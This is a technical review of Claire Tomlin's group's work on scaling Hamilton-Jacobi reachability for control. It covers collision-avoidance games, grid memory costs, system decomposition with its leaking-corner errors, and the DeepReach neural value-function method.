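# Claire Tomlin's work on scaling Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to high-dimensional systems

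## What Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes, what it costs, and the options in the 2017 overview

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for finding the states from which a controlled system can still avoid danger. The user supplies a model of the system, such as an aircraft or a robot, the states to avoid, and a limit on how strongly wind or other outside influences can push it. The method returns the set of states from which a controller can keep the system safe against any influence within that limit, together with the controller itself. But the standard computation fills in a table with one entry for every combination of values of the state variables (position, heading, speed and so on), so the table grows exponentially with the number of variables.

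Claire Tomlin, who holds an engineering chair at Berkeley and previously taught at Stanford, has worked on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and its uses in air traffic and robotics for more than two decades. She did much of her work on the method's computational demands with Somil Bansal, Mo Chen and Sylvia Herbert, all at Berkeley at the time. Their 2017 tutorial, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explains the theory, documents the software and reviews the known ways to reduce those demands.

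### Two aircraft that must not collide

Bansal and colleagues open with the American rule that aircraft en route must stay five miles apart horizontally. The problem is to find the starting positions from which the pilot of one aircraft can be sure of keeping that distance, whatever the other aircraft does within its physical limits.

Mitchell (2007), in *Reach Sets and the Hamilton-Jacobi Equation*, a set of slides on joint work with Tomlin, gives numbers for a collision-avoidance example with two aircraft. Both aircraft fly at speed 5, each can turn at a rate of at most 1, and a collision means coming within 5 units of each other. The tightest turn has a radius of 5 (speed divided by turn rate), the same as the collision distance, so neither aircraft can avoid a collision by turning at the last moment.

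Two aircraft in level flight have six state variables between them, a position in the plane and a heading each. A collision depends only on where one is relative to the other, so Mitchell fixes the evader at the origin and keeps three: the pursuer's relative position (x₁, x₂) and its relative heading x₃. Writing u for the evader's turn rate (the control), d for the pursuer's (the disturbance) and v for the common speed, the state changes as follows:

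x₁' = −v + v cos x₃ + u x₂

x₂' = v sin x₃ − u x₁

x₃' = d − u

This is one instance of the general form x' = f(x,u,d), where f gives the rate of change of the state x from the state, the control u and the disturbance d. The theory applies to any system of this form, including nonlinear ones, as long as u and d stay within known bounds.

The states to avoid form the target set. A target function l(x) is zero or negative on this set and positive everywhere else. In this example, l(x) = √(x₁² + x₂²) − 5, the distance between the aircraft minus the permitted minimum. Because l(x) measures how close the aircraft come, not just whether they collide, calculus can handle the problem.

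### The game and its value

The evader picks u to keep l as large as possible and the pursuer picks d to make it as small as possible. The horizon runs from a negative time t up to 0. The value function V(x,t) is the lowest value that l takes along the trajectory from x when both play their best:

V(x,t) = min over d, max over u, of the lowest l(x(s)) for s between t and 0

In this theory, the disturbance may respond to the control's past and present values, but not to its future ones. Such a response is called a non-anticipative strategy, which means that if two control signals agree up to some moment, the responses to them must also agree up to that moment. This deliberately favors the disturbance. A guarantee has to cover the worst gust that could occur for whatever the pilot does, even though real wind does not react to the pilot. Mitchell's rule is that if the order of the inputs gives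 either one an advantage, the disturbance should get it. For the two aircraft, the order makes no difference because u and d enter the dynamics in separate terms.

The equation for V comes from looking a very short time δ ahead. The lowest l along the trajectory occurs either right now, in which case it is l(x), or later, in which case it is the value at the state reached after δ. So

V(x,t) = min{ l(x), max over u, min over d, of V(x + δf, t + δ) }

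To first order, V(x + δf, t + δ) equals V(x,t) + δ(dV/dt + ∇V · f), where ∇V, the gradient, lists how fast V changes in each state variable. Subtracting V(x,t) from both sides and letting δ shrink leaves the equation that Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, take as their starting point:

min{ dV/dt + H, l − V } = 0, with V(x,0) = l(x)

H = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x,u,d)

H, the Hamiltonian, is the rate at which V changes because the state moves, when both sides act optimally at that instant. Where the closest approach still lies ahead, dV/dt + H is zero, because the eventual closest approach, and therefore V, stays constant as the aircraft fly towards it along the optimal trajectory. Where the closest approach is happening now, l − V is zero. The smaller of these two terms must be zero, so neither can be negative and V cannot exceed l. A trajectory that enters the target set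 therefore counts as unsafe even if it later leaves. With no time left, the closest approach is the present distance, so V(x,0) = l(x). A solver starts from this condition and steps backwards in time.

For the aircraft the Hamiltonian has a closed form. With p₁, p₂, p₃ for the components of ∇V and a turn-rate limit of 1,

H = p₁(−v + v cos x₃) + p₂ v sin x₃ + |p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃| − |p₃|

The first absolute value is the evader's best turn and the second is the pursuer's. (The formula printed in *DeepReach* gives these two terms the opposite signs, which would describe an evader trying to collide. It seems to be a slip, as the general definition of H in the same paper is the one above.)

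Once V is known, the rest takes little computation. The states with V at most zero form the backward reachable tube, from which the pursuer can force a collision, and all states outside it are safe. The safe control is the u that maximizes H. Here, that is a full turn one way when p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃ is positive and a full turn the other way when it is negative. Bansal and Tomlin point out that the evader can use any control outside the tube, as long as the safe control takes over at the boundary. This makes the method attractive as a safety layer around another controller that may perform much better but with much weaker guarantees.

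The guarantee covers only the time horizon used in the computation, unless V has stopped changing as the horizon grows. It also holds only for the assumed model and disturbance bounds.

For years the literature was wrong about states where V is exactly zero. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, including Tomlin and Herbert, 2026) shows that reading "V at most zero" as "unsafe" needs two extra conditions. The unsafe set must include its own boundary, and the velocities available to the disturbance must form a convex set, one with no gaps. In the paper's counterexample, a state drifts towards a single forbidden point with sideways speed u + d, where the control u can take any value from −1 to 1 but the disturbance d can only be −1 or 1. By switching fast enough, the disturbance can bring the state arbitrarily near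 the point, so V is zero. But it can't force the state to hit the point, because d can never be 0. The control can wait for a slight drift to one side and then push that way. States with V strictly above or below zero are unaffected, and Hirsch and colleagues tell practitioners not to worry.

### Sets and tubes

The tube contains the states from which the system enters the target set at some time within the horizon. The backward reachable set contains those from which the system is in the target set exactly at the end. Suppose neither aircraft can turn, and they approach head-on from 15 units apart. They close at 10 units per second, come within 5 units after one second, pass, and are 15 units apart again after three. For a three-second horizon, this starting state belongs to the tube but not to the set. The tube is therefore the right choice for checking safety, while the set is useful when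 timing matters, as when a vehicle has to arrive somewhere at a prescribed moment. The equation for the set is shorter, dV/dt + H = 0, because the l − V term drops out.

When the target is a place to reach, the control minimises the value function and the disturbance maximises it. The resulting sets and tubes are called maximal because they contain the states from which some control can bring the system into the target. When the target is to be avoided, they are called minimal and contain the states from which the system enters it whatever the control does. In *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) count five standard tasks when constraints along the way are included, and give a single formulation that covers them.

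### What a grid costs

For most systems no formula for V exists, so a solver stores V at the points of a grid and works backwards from t = 0, estimating ∇V at each point from its neighbours. With 101 grid points per variable the table for one moment in time has these sizes:

| State dimension | Values to store | Memory at 8 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.03 million | 8.2 megabytes |
| 4 | 104 million | 0.83 gigabytes |
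| 5 | 10.5 billion | 84 gigabytes |
| 6 | 1.06 trillion | 8.5 terabytes |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 880 million terabytes |

The rows for 3 and 6 show that Mitchell's relative coordinates, which describe the same two aircraft in three dimensions instead of six, reduce the memory needed to a millionth. Computing time grows slightly faster than memory because a finer grid also requires shorter time steps. In six dimensions, halving the grid spacing means 64 times as many points and twice as many time steps, so 128 times the work.

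All the software in the 2017 overview works this way. Ian Mitchell's toolboxLS, written in MATLAB, solves the equations. A companion package, helperOC, sets up reachability problems for it, and Ken Tanabe's BEACLS reimplements both in C++ with support for graphics processors. Bansal and colleagues work through an example of a simple car with a position and a heading. The user writes down the dynamics, derives the best control and worst disturbance from the gradient by hand, chooses the grid and the target, and specifies whether the control minimises or maximises. The user also chooses between computing a set and a tube by setting the minWith option to "none" or "zero", respectively. This option is easy to overlook, and computing a set when a tube is needed can leave out unsafe states.

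Bansal and Tomlin put the limit at about five dimensions. As the table shows, a fine grid in five variables already exceeds the memory of an ordinary workstation, so the only option from there is a coarser grid. Bansal and Tomlin mention attempts at seven dimensions on very coarse grids, where numerical errors quickly built up. Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022) reached six dimensions with *OptimizedDP*, a faster solver from Chen's group at Simon Fraser University. Their six-dimensional run used 25 points per variable, which is one every 83 centimetres for a position that ranges over 20 metres. It took about a day on a 16-thread desktop processor, and the MATLAB toolbox could not do it. Bui and colleagues regard six as the practical limit for a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), likewise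 gives six as the most dimensions anyone has used in practice.

Graphics processors have since made small problems very fast to solve. Molu (2024), in *LevelSetPy*, released a GPU package for the same grid equations. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve the two-aircraft problem with 101 points per variable in 0.10 seconds and a four-dimensional pursuit problem with 51 points per variable in 0.22 seconds, both on a single workstation card. The established GPU library they compare against takes 0.80 and 3.9 seconds on the same card. A robot can now recompute its safe set while moving, as the wind or the road changes, instead of looking up one computed beforehand. The added speed does little to make higher-dimensional problems solvable, because six variables at 51 points each would need 70 gigabytes for one copy of V even at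 4 bytes per value, and the card has 20. Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that they "only move the constants", and above four dimensions they still recommend decomposition or learned value functions. Molu, Renganathan and Cho (2026), in *HJ-Gauss*, also still call grids impractical for high-dimensional systems.

People use a grid despite the computation it requires because it can handle nonlinear dynamics, an adversary and sets of any shape at once. Other methods, such as those that represent sets as polytopes or ellipsoids, scale to higher dimensions, but they mostly require linear dynamics or sets of a convenient shape. Every way of reducing the computation gives up some of the grid method's generality.

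### Choosing a method from the 2017 overview

The overview is best read as a list of trade-offs. For a system of eight or ten variables, the first question is probably whether the variables fall into suitable smaller groups. If they do, exact decomposition solves each group on its own small grid with no loss of accuracy, and Bansal and colleagues show results for quadrotor models with six and ten variables. If they almost do, approximate decomposition treats the variables that prevent a clean split as disturbances. This keeps the answer conservative (wrong only in the safe direction) but may leave out much of the safe set.

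If the dynamics are linear, there is a way to avoid the grid altogether. For a linear system a change of variables removes the state from the Hamiltonian, leaving H(p,s), a function of the gradient and time only. When l is also convex, the generalized Hopf formula gives the value at a single point:

V(x,t) = max over p of { p · x − c(p) + the integral of H(p,s) for s from t to 0 }

where c(p), the convex conjugate of l, is the largest value of p · y − l(y) over all states y. The search runs over a vector p with as many entries as there are state variables. Ten variables mean an optimisation over ten numbers, where the grid needed 10²⁰ entries. *Algorithm for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for State-dependent Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (2017) derives formulas of this type, including one for linear differential games.

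The optimisation can have several local peaks, so the overview recommends starting it from many points. A search that misses the highest peak returns a V that is too low, which is a conservative error when the target is unsafe. The formula as written also solves the equation for the set, without the l − V term, and gives V at only one state at a time. That is enough for a vehicle that needs to check its current state, but much less useful to an engineer who wants to see the whole safe region.

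The main restriction on these methods is linearity. *Perspectives on characteristics based curse-of-dimensionality-free numerical approaches for solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations (2017)* concludes that, for games with an adversary, they existed only for "rather narrow classes of linear control systems". Later work has partly relaxed this restriction. According to Weekly and Bayen, newer methods replace a nonlinear system with a linear one and treat the error as a further adversary, which keeps the answer conservative. Park and Osher (2025) propose another pointwise method. They describe the computation it needs as nearly independent of dimension, and they guarantee that it converges.

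*FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for vehicles that must plan around obstacles they discover as they move. Planning with a full model of the vehicle is too slow, and planning with a crude one produces paths the vehicle cannot follow. FaSTrack therefore plans with the crude model and uses the full model to track the plan. A reachability computation done beforehand bounds how far the vehicle can stray from the plan. This computation is again a game, in which the tracking controller tries to keep the difference between the two models small. The game treats the planner's moves and the wind as opponents that widen it. Because the planner counts as an opponent, the bound holds for any path it might produce. The vehicle is safe if the plan stays at least that far from every obstacle.

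They demonstrate the method on a quadrotor with ten state variables, which follows a path that a standard random-search planner drew in three-dimensional space. The drawback is that the planner cannot use a gap narrower than the bound allows, even if the vehicle could fit through it. The method also still requires a grid computation, done offline, for a game about as large as the full model, and a ten-variable game has to be split up before it fits on any grid. The longer *FaSTrack* (2021) adds a five-variable car and an eight-variable quadrotor. It leaves open which pairs of models have a value function that converges, which is necessary for a bound that holds indefinitely.

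Each added vehicle brings its own variables, so planning jointly for ten aircraft with three variables each is a thirty-dimensional problem. *Safe Sequential Path Planning of Multi-Vehicle Systems via Double-Obstacle Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs Variational Inequality* (2014) avoids this by ranking the vehicles. The top vehicle plans as if alone. Each later one treats the danger zones around all higher-ranked vehicles as moving obstacles and solves a reachability problem in its own three variables, so the ten aircraft require ten three-dimensional problems. In any pair, the lower-ranked vehicle has planned around the other, so all the vehicles are safe.

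That first version assumed no wind and perfect knowledge of the other vehicles' positions. *Safe Sequential Path Planning Under Disturbances and Imperfect Information* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2016) removed both assumptions with three methods that differ in what information the vehicles share. *Robust Sequential Path Planning Under Disturbances and Adversarial Intruder* (Chen, Bansal and colleagues, 2016) then allowed for one hostile intruder. Computation grows linearly with the number of vehicles when there are only disturbances, and quadratically when there is also an intruder. Each path is the best available given the ranking, but the paths together may not be best for the group, and low-ranked vehicles have to plan around all those above them. Someone must also have the authority to impose the ranking, which seems reasonable for delivery drones under a traffic manager but unworkable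 against an opponent.

Where nobody can impose one, the overview describes a looser approach that solves the game for each pair of vehicles, then uses an integer program (an optimisation over yes-or-no choices) to choose which vehicle avoids which. This approach has a safety proof for three vehicles and has been simulated with eight.

The overview has one short subsection on neural networks. Replacing the table with a network requires little structure in the dynamics, but it leaves the user without a guarantee that the answer is right. Bansal and colleagues cited results for systems with two and three variables, which a grid can already handle, and the gain they reported was lower memory use. They left open how the networks would scale with dimension and what guarantees were possible, though they noted that conservative guarantees could be obtained in some cases.

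## Splitting a system into smaller subsystems

In the two-aircraft problem, relative coordinates cut six variables to three. Most systems can't be reduced this way, but many have some variables that don't affect each other. For example, a car's heading changes both its x and y positions, but neither position affects the other. Chen, Herbert and colleagues, including Bansal and Tomlin, use this in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016; journal version 2018) to split one large problem into several small ones. In some cases, combining the small solutions gives exactly the same answer as solving the problem on the full grid.

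### Four steps, worked on a car

The paper's running example is the Dubins car, which drives at a constant speed v and controls only its turn rate u:

x' = v cos θ

y' = v sin θ

θ' = u

The first step is to look for self-contained subsystems, which are groups of variables whose rates of change depend only on the group itself and the inputs. Here (x, θ) is one and (y, θ) is another. They may overlap, and both contain the heading θ. In general, the state has to divide into parts z₁, z₂ and w such that

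z₁' = f₁(z₁, w, u)

z₂' = f₂(z₂, w, u)

w' = g(w, u)

The subsystems are then (z₁, w) and (z₂, w). The same scheme works for more than two.

The second step is to write the target set in terms of the subsystems. The car's obstacle is a square, |x| ≤ 0.5 and |y| ≤ 0.5. The subsystem (x, θ) has no y, so in it the obstacle is |x| ≤ 0.5. The back-projection of this set contains all full states with |x| ≤ 0.5, which form an infinite strip. The condition |y| ≤ 0.5 gives another strip, and the square is the intersection of the two. A target can also be a union. For example, if the car has to stay inside a square room, the unsafe set contains every state where x or y is out of range. For an obstacle that fits neither form, an engineer can use an intersection that contains it. Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016) point out that this is conservative in the earlier conference paper, *Exact and Efficient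 Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition*.

The third step is to solve each subsystem on its own grid. The fourth is to combine the solutions in the same way as the targets. For an intersection, the value at a full state is the larger of the two subsystem values, max(V₁, V₂), and for a union it is the smaller. A program doesn't need to fill in a full-dimensional table, because it can look up V₁ and V₂ whenever it needs the value at some state. In *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (2015), an earlier paper on systems whose parts share no variables, skipping the full table made it possible to use many more grid points.

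These steps give backward reachable sets, which only describe the end of the horizon. Tubes need extra work.

### Why avoiding an obstacle is exact

A starting state is safe if some control leaves the car outside the square at the end of the horizon. Being outside the square means being outside the x strip or the y strip, so the state is safe if some control gets the car outside the x strip or some control gets it outside the y strip. Each condition involves only one subsystem and can be checked on that subsystem's grid. A full state is therefore unsafe exactly when both subsystem states are unsafe, which gives the intersection from the fourth step.

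The argument works because the car needs only one of the two escapes, so it doesn't matter if they call for opposite turns. The decomposition is also exact when the target is a union of two goals, because reaching either one is enough.

Chen and colleagues checked the result on the car with a horizon of 0.5, where a full three-dimensional solution is still feasible. With 251 points per axis, the full computation took about 80 minutes on a desktop computer and the decomposed one took about 30 seconds. Most of the difference comes from grid size, since the full grid has 251³ (15.8 million) points and the two 251² grids have 126,000 in total. The two computed sets were indistinguishable in the plots. The decomposed set should be slightly more accurate, because the solver smooths the solution more in higher dimensions.

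The same proof covers a six-dimensional quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Its variables are horizontal position and velocity, vertical position and velocity, tilt and tilt rate, and its controls are two thrusts. It splits into a horizontal and a vertical subsystem with four variables each, which share the tilt, the tilt rate and both thrusts. At 101 points per axis, the two smaller grids need 1.7 gigabytes in total, while the full grid would need 8.5 terabytes. Chen and colleagues had no full solution to compare with, so the claim that the result is exact rests on the proof.

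### When the subsystems need different controls

The car in the room has a harder task, because it must keep both x and y in range with the same steering. Each subsystem may have a control that works, but if these controls differ, the car can't use both. The same problem arises when the target is an intersection of sets, because one control has to bring both subsystems to their goals. In either case, the combined answer can mark unsafe states as safe or unreachable goals as reachable.

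A small example shows how large the error can be. Two tanks each leak at a rate of 0.5, and a pump can move water between them in either direction at a rate of up to 1. With u for the pump rate, the water levels follow

z₁' = u − 0.5

z₂' = −u − 0.5

and the system fails if either level drops to zero. Both start at 0.2. Tank 1 is safe on its own, because pumping at u = 1 makes its level rise at a rate of 0.5. Tank 2 is safe on its own with u = −1. The decomposition therefore counts the starting state as safe. But the pump only moves water around. The total starts at 0.4 and falls at a rate of 1 whatever the pump does, so at least one tank must be empty by time 0.4. For a horizon of 1, the combined subsystems give a value of 0.7, while the true value is −0.3 (the equations allow negative levels).

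The conflict disappears if each subsystem has its own control and no control acts on the shared variables. All four cases are then exact. The ten-dimensional quadrotor near hover meets this condition. The commanded pitch governs position, velocity, pitch and pitch rate in one horizontal direction, and the commanded roll does the same in the other. Vertical thrust governs height and climb rate. The system therefore splits into two four-variable subsystems and one two-variable subsystem, which share no variables or controls. Chen and colleagues used these subsystems to compute the states from which the quadrotor can reach a box around the origin.

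According to *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021), the split reduces a ten-dimensional quadrotor problem from about 10¹⁷ grid points to 5.76 million for the four-dimensional subsystems and 10,000 for the two-dimensional one. But a single four-dimensional subsystem still took 1.6 hours, which is too slow to repeat in flight when the wind is stronger than expected. The paper combines decomposition with warm-starting, in which the solver begins from an existing solution, and a grid that changes during the computation. Together, the three techniques cut the first computation to 144 seconds and an update to 42 seconds.

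A shared disturbance does less harm than a shared control. Each subsystem prepares for the gust that is worst for it, and the two gusts may be ones that could never occur together. This overstates the danger, so results that were exact become conservative. When Chen and colleagues let a disturbance act on the car's heading, which both subsystems contain, the decomposed unsafe region was larger than the true one in places. Without the heading disturbance, the two regions matched. Their results for sets are as follows:

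| Task | Shared control | Separate controls | Shared control, shared disturbance | Separate controls, shared disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an intersection | Exact | Exact | Conservative | Conservative |
| Reach a union | Exact | Exact | Conservative | Conservative |
| Avoid a union | Can fail | Exact | Can fail | Conservative |
| Reach an intersection | Can fail | Exact | Can fail | Conservative |

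### Leaking corners and their repair

Researchers use the term "leaking corners" for states where the combined value differs from the true one. Lee, Chen and Tomlin published a paper on removing them in 2019. He, Gong and colleagues (2023) use admissible control sets to make the subsystems' controls consistent. Their method gives exact reachable sets if the target splits exactly. Otherwise, it gives an approximation, which a local update on the full grid can make exact. The method only handles systems with a single control input. They released their code as *Admissible-Control-Reconstruction*.

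*Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues, 2025) removes that restriction by comparing the two subsystem values. If tank 1 is nearly empty and tank 2 is nearly full, the pump can be used entirely for tank 1. Tank 2 loses water but still ends up higher than tank 1, so the combined answer is right. The conflict only matters when the two values are close. The method therefore flags every state where V₁ and V₂ differ by less than a threshold Δ, which is how much the better-off subsystem loses under the control that is best for the other one. For the tanks and a horizon of 1, Δ is 2, because tank 2 ends 0.5 above its starting level under the control that is best for it and 1.5 below that level under the control that is best for tank 1.

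The method then recomputes the flagged states with the full-dimensional equation. Wherever the new value differs from the combined one, it also recomputes the neighbouring states, continuing until it finds no more differences. It does this at every time step. He and colleagues assume that the control enters the dynamics linearly and has a bounded norm (overall size). They also assume that every connected patch of leaking corners contains a state where V₁ and V₂ are equal, which gives the search a place to start.

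Their first test is a point in the plane that has to reach a square and can move in any direction at a speed of up to 1. The speed limit links its two controls, the velocities in x and y, because a point moving at full speed in x can't also move in y. On a grid of 101 by 101 points, the combined solution was wrong at 1,344 states after ten time steps. The threshold flagged only 1,001 states, so it can't have found all the errors by itself, but no errors above 0.001 remained after the search through the neighbours. The procedure took 0.165 seconds, compared with 0.336 for solving the full problem directly.

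The second test is a six-dimensional quadrotor with 21 grid points per axis. After one time step of 0.02 seconds, 3.9 million of the 86 million grid values were wrong, and the update corrected them all. This took 50 seconds, including 2.4 for the decomposition. A horizon of 0.1 seconds, which is very short for a quadrotor, took 263 seconds. The threshold grew from 0.04 to 0.204 over that horizon, so longer horizons probably require recomputing a larger share of the grid. Parallel code would reduce the computation time, since the correction step ran in ordinary Python on one thread. Memory is the harder problem, because the update works on the full six-dimensional table that decomposition was supposed to avoid.

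### From sets to tubes

Safety checks usually need a reachable tube rather than a reachable set. When the goal is to reach a union of sets, combining the subsystems' tubes is enough. The same is true for avoiding a union if the subsystems have separate controls.

When the target is the intersection of subsystem targets, the subsystem tubes don't show when a trajectory enters each one. Suppose a car that can't steer is inside the strip |x| ≤ 0.5 from time 1 to time 2 and inside the strip |y| ≤ 0.5 from time 3 to time 4. Its starting state belongs to both subsystem tubes, but the car is never in the square where the strips overlap. Chen and colleagues therefore intersect the subsystem sets at each moment and then take the union of these intersections. This gives the exact tube when the goal is to reach a target and there are no disturbances.

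Theorem 3 in the 2016 preprint states that, when the goal is to avoid a set, the union of the reachable sets equals the tube if none of the sets is empty. This is false. A counterexample is a point that starts at −1.5 and moves to the right, x' = u, at a speed u that the control can set anywhere from 1 to 2. The unsafe set is the interval from 0 to 1 and everything from 100 upwards, and the horizon is 2.

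Even at the lowest speed, the point reaches 0 at time 1.5, and it can't jump over the interval. Every control therefore leads into the unsafe set within the horizon, so the starting state belongs to the tube. It would belong to one of the sets only if the point were in the interval at the same moment under every control. This never happens, because at full speed the point leaves the interval at time 1.25, before it can arrive at the lowest speed. The union therefore does not contain this state. A point that starts above 100 stays there, so none of the sets is empty, and the theorem's condition holds. Around the interval, the true tube runs from −2 to 1 and the union only from −1 to 1, so the union omits a third of the unsafe states there.

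The proof fails where Chen and colleagues conclude that a state belongs to the reachable set for a given moment because one control leads the system into the unsafe set at that moment. To belong to that reachable set, the state must lead to the unsafe set at that moment under every control. If a state is outside all the reachable sets, then for each moment, some control keeps the system out of the unsafe set then, but it may not be the same control for every moment.

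In the paper's car example, the tube from this procedure matched the direct solution, so the error doesn't always appear. For anyone who needs a guarantee, the intersection of the subsystem tubes is the better choice. It may include harmless states, such as that of the car that can't steer, but it contains every unsafe one, because if every control leads into the square at some moment, every control also leads into each of the two strips at some moment.

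### When no clean split exists

Many systems have no self-contained subsystems smaller than the whole. The two aircraft in relative coordinates are an example, because x₁' depends on x₂ and x₂' depends on x₁. Approximate decomposition removes such a link by treating the missing variable as a disturbance. The subsystem (x₁, x₃) keeps its equation

x₁' = −v + v cos x₃ + u x₂

but an imaginary opponent now picks x₂ from the whole range of interest. The real x₂ is always one of the opponent's options, so the result is conservative.

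Letting the opponent choose x₂ can be very conservative. The opponent may choose the sign of x₂ after the evader has chosen its turn, so the term u x₂ never helps the evader. If x₂ can be as large as 20, this term can push x₁ in the wrong direction at a rate of 20, four times the speed of the aircraft. *Guaranteed-Safe Approximate Reachability via State Dependency-Based Decomposition* (2019) presents a way to limit this conservatism. It represents the dynamics as a graph of which variables depend on which, and uses the graph to choose the subsystems.

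An older alternative, Mitchell and Tomlin's 2003 projection method, solves several low-dimensional problems, and each solution overestimates the projection of the unsafe set onto a few of the variables. For linear systems, a change of coordinates can make a split possible where the original variables don't allow one. Bansal and colleagues describe two methods of this kind and call the loss of accuracy small.

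Engineers can also combine exact and approximate decomposition, for example by treating a variable that prevents an exact split as a disturbance and then splitting the rest of the system exactly. This works best when that variable has a narrow range or a weak effect. If all the variables affect each other strongly, the artificial disturbances can become so large that the method finds hardly any safe states.

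## Training a neural network to represent the value function: DeepReach

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin released as a preprint in 2020 and published in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state x and a time t and returns an estimate of V(x,t). It keeps the full state and the full reachability equation and, unlike decomposition, doesn't need the variables to separate. The network has several hundred thousand adjustable parameters. An extra state variable adds only 512 more, but would make a grid with 101 points per axis 101 times as large.

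### Training on the equation itself

Networks usually learn from solved examples, which here would be states with known values of V. In ten dimensions nobody has such examples, because computing them is the original problem. But anyone can check a candidate V without knowing the right answer, by putting it into the reachability equation and seeing how far the result is from zero. DeepReach trains the network to make this error small at randomly chosen points. For a sample (x,t), the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

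|V(x,0) − l(x)| + λ |min{ dV/dt + H, l(x) − V(x,t) }|

The first term applies only to samples at the final time, t = 0, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. (The published formula has a stray minus sign in front of l(x) in the second term.) Without the first term, training could settle on a useless constant solution. Any constant below the lowest value of l satisfies the equation, because its derivatives are zero and l − V is positive.

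The solution at each time depends on the solution at later times, so Bansal and Tomlin train the network backward from the final time, 0. They first train on that time alone, for 10,000 iterations, until the network reproduces l. Over the next 100,000 iterations, they gradually extend the range of sampled times back to the start of the horizon. Each iteration uses 65,000 states drawn uniformly at random.

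The method needs accurate gradients of V for both training and control. The loss contains dV/dt and, through H, the gradient ∇V, so a network with poor gradients gets a misleading training signal. The controller also uses ∇V. In the two-aircraft game, ∇V determines which way the evader turns, so a network with nearly correct values but wrong gradients can steer the aircraft into a collision.

This is why the choice of activation function, which each unit of the network applies to its weighted inputs, matters so much. The common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network using ReLU represents V with linear pieces, so the gradient is constant within each piece and jumps between them. Tanh and sigmoid are smooth, but earlier work had found that networks using such functions represent derivatives poorly even with plenty of data. DeepReach uses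 sine functions, whose derivatives are shifted sines. Bansal and Tomlin also trained networks with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid on the two-aircraft game, from five random starts each, and the mean squared errors of these networks were about ten times as large as DeepReach's.

### Tests in three to ten dimensions

The first test is the two-aircraft game in relative coordinates, with a speed of 0.75 metres per second, a maximum turn rate of 3 radians per second and a collision distance of 0.25 metres. As in Mitchell's example, the radius of the tightest turn equals the collision distance, so this is the same game at a smaller scale. The network had three layers of 512 units and trained for 16 hours on one graphics processor. Its mean squared error against the analytical solution was 1.9 × 10⁻⁴.

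DeepReach's unsafe region differed from a grid solution's by 0.43% in volume. Bansal and Tomlin describe this figure both as unsafe states marked safe and as errors in either direction, so it isn't clear how many of the errors were dangerous. The test is useful because it has a known answer, but DeepReach isn't needed for a three-variable problem, which a grid can solve in a fraction of a second.

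Bansal and Tomlin then trained the network on the same game in six variables, the position and heading of each vehicle, without building in the fact that only relative position matters. Training took 17 hours, and the error was 2.1 × 10⁻⁴. Doubling the number of variables barely increased the training time, which Bansal and Tomlin attribute to the unchanged complexity of the solution. The network still had to learn the three-dimensional function, written in more variables, so the result doesn't show that training would be as fast for a game in which all six variables matter separately.

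The nine-dimensional test has two evaders and one pursuer, which tries to make any two of the three vehicles collide. The usual shortcut, solving the game for each pair and combining the unsafe sets, misses states where an evader can escape the pursuer only by turning into the other evader. After 20 hours of training, the network marked a region of such states as unsafe. When all three vehicles followed the learned value function, the evaders collided with each other if the pursuer started inside this region and narrowly avoided a collision if it started just outside.

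Bansal and Tomlin had no reference solution to compare with, and these simulations are weaker evidence than they look because the same network chose the moves of both sides. Evaders with a better strategy might have escaped. In fact, no collision occurred from the same unsafe start when the evaders followed the pairwise solutions. Bansal and Tomlin take this as a sign that the danger comes from the three-way interaction, but that follows only if the pursuer also used the pairwise solution and missed a chance to cause a collision. They don't say whether it did. Relative coordinates would reduce this game to six variables, so a coarse grid could now provide a rough check.

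In the ten-dimensional test, two cars have to pass each other beside a stranded vehicle. Each car has a position, a heading, a speed and a steering angle. This is a reach-avoid problem, in which both cars must reach their goals without colliding or leaving the road, and the equation needs an extra term for these constraints. The network controls both cars, so they cooperate. Training took 25 hours.

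The cars collided without the safety controller, but with it the oncoming car swerved towards the kerb and the other passed closer to the stranded vehicle. The same network also handled a second scenario, in which one car kept to a fixed path and the other had to swerve harder. Again there was no reference solution, and the evidence is a few simulated drives.

Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that training is too slow to repeat while a vehicle is moving, and that the network will inevitably make errors, which makes a theoretical guarantee difficult. They don't expect to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general, but they suggest that many robotic systems have value functions with a simpler, low-dimensional structure that a network can exploit.

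Bansal and Tomlin's code is public, with one script per experiment. Their example command for the two-aircraft game sets the minWith option to "target", which selects a tube.

### Building in the final condition

The easiest improvement is to make the network satisfy the final condition automatically. Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, combine l with the network's output N so that the result is exact at t = 0. The form now in common use is

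V(x,t) = l(x) − t N(x,t)

Since t is negative before the end of the horizon, the factor −t is the time remaining. At t = 0 the network's contribution is zero, so V equals l whatever the parameters are. This makes the first term of the loss and λ unnecessary. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), balancing the two terms took extra tuning and could destabilise training.

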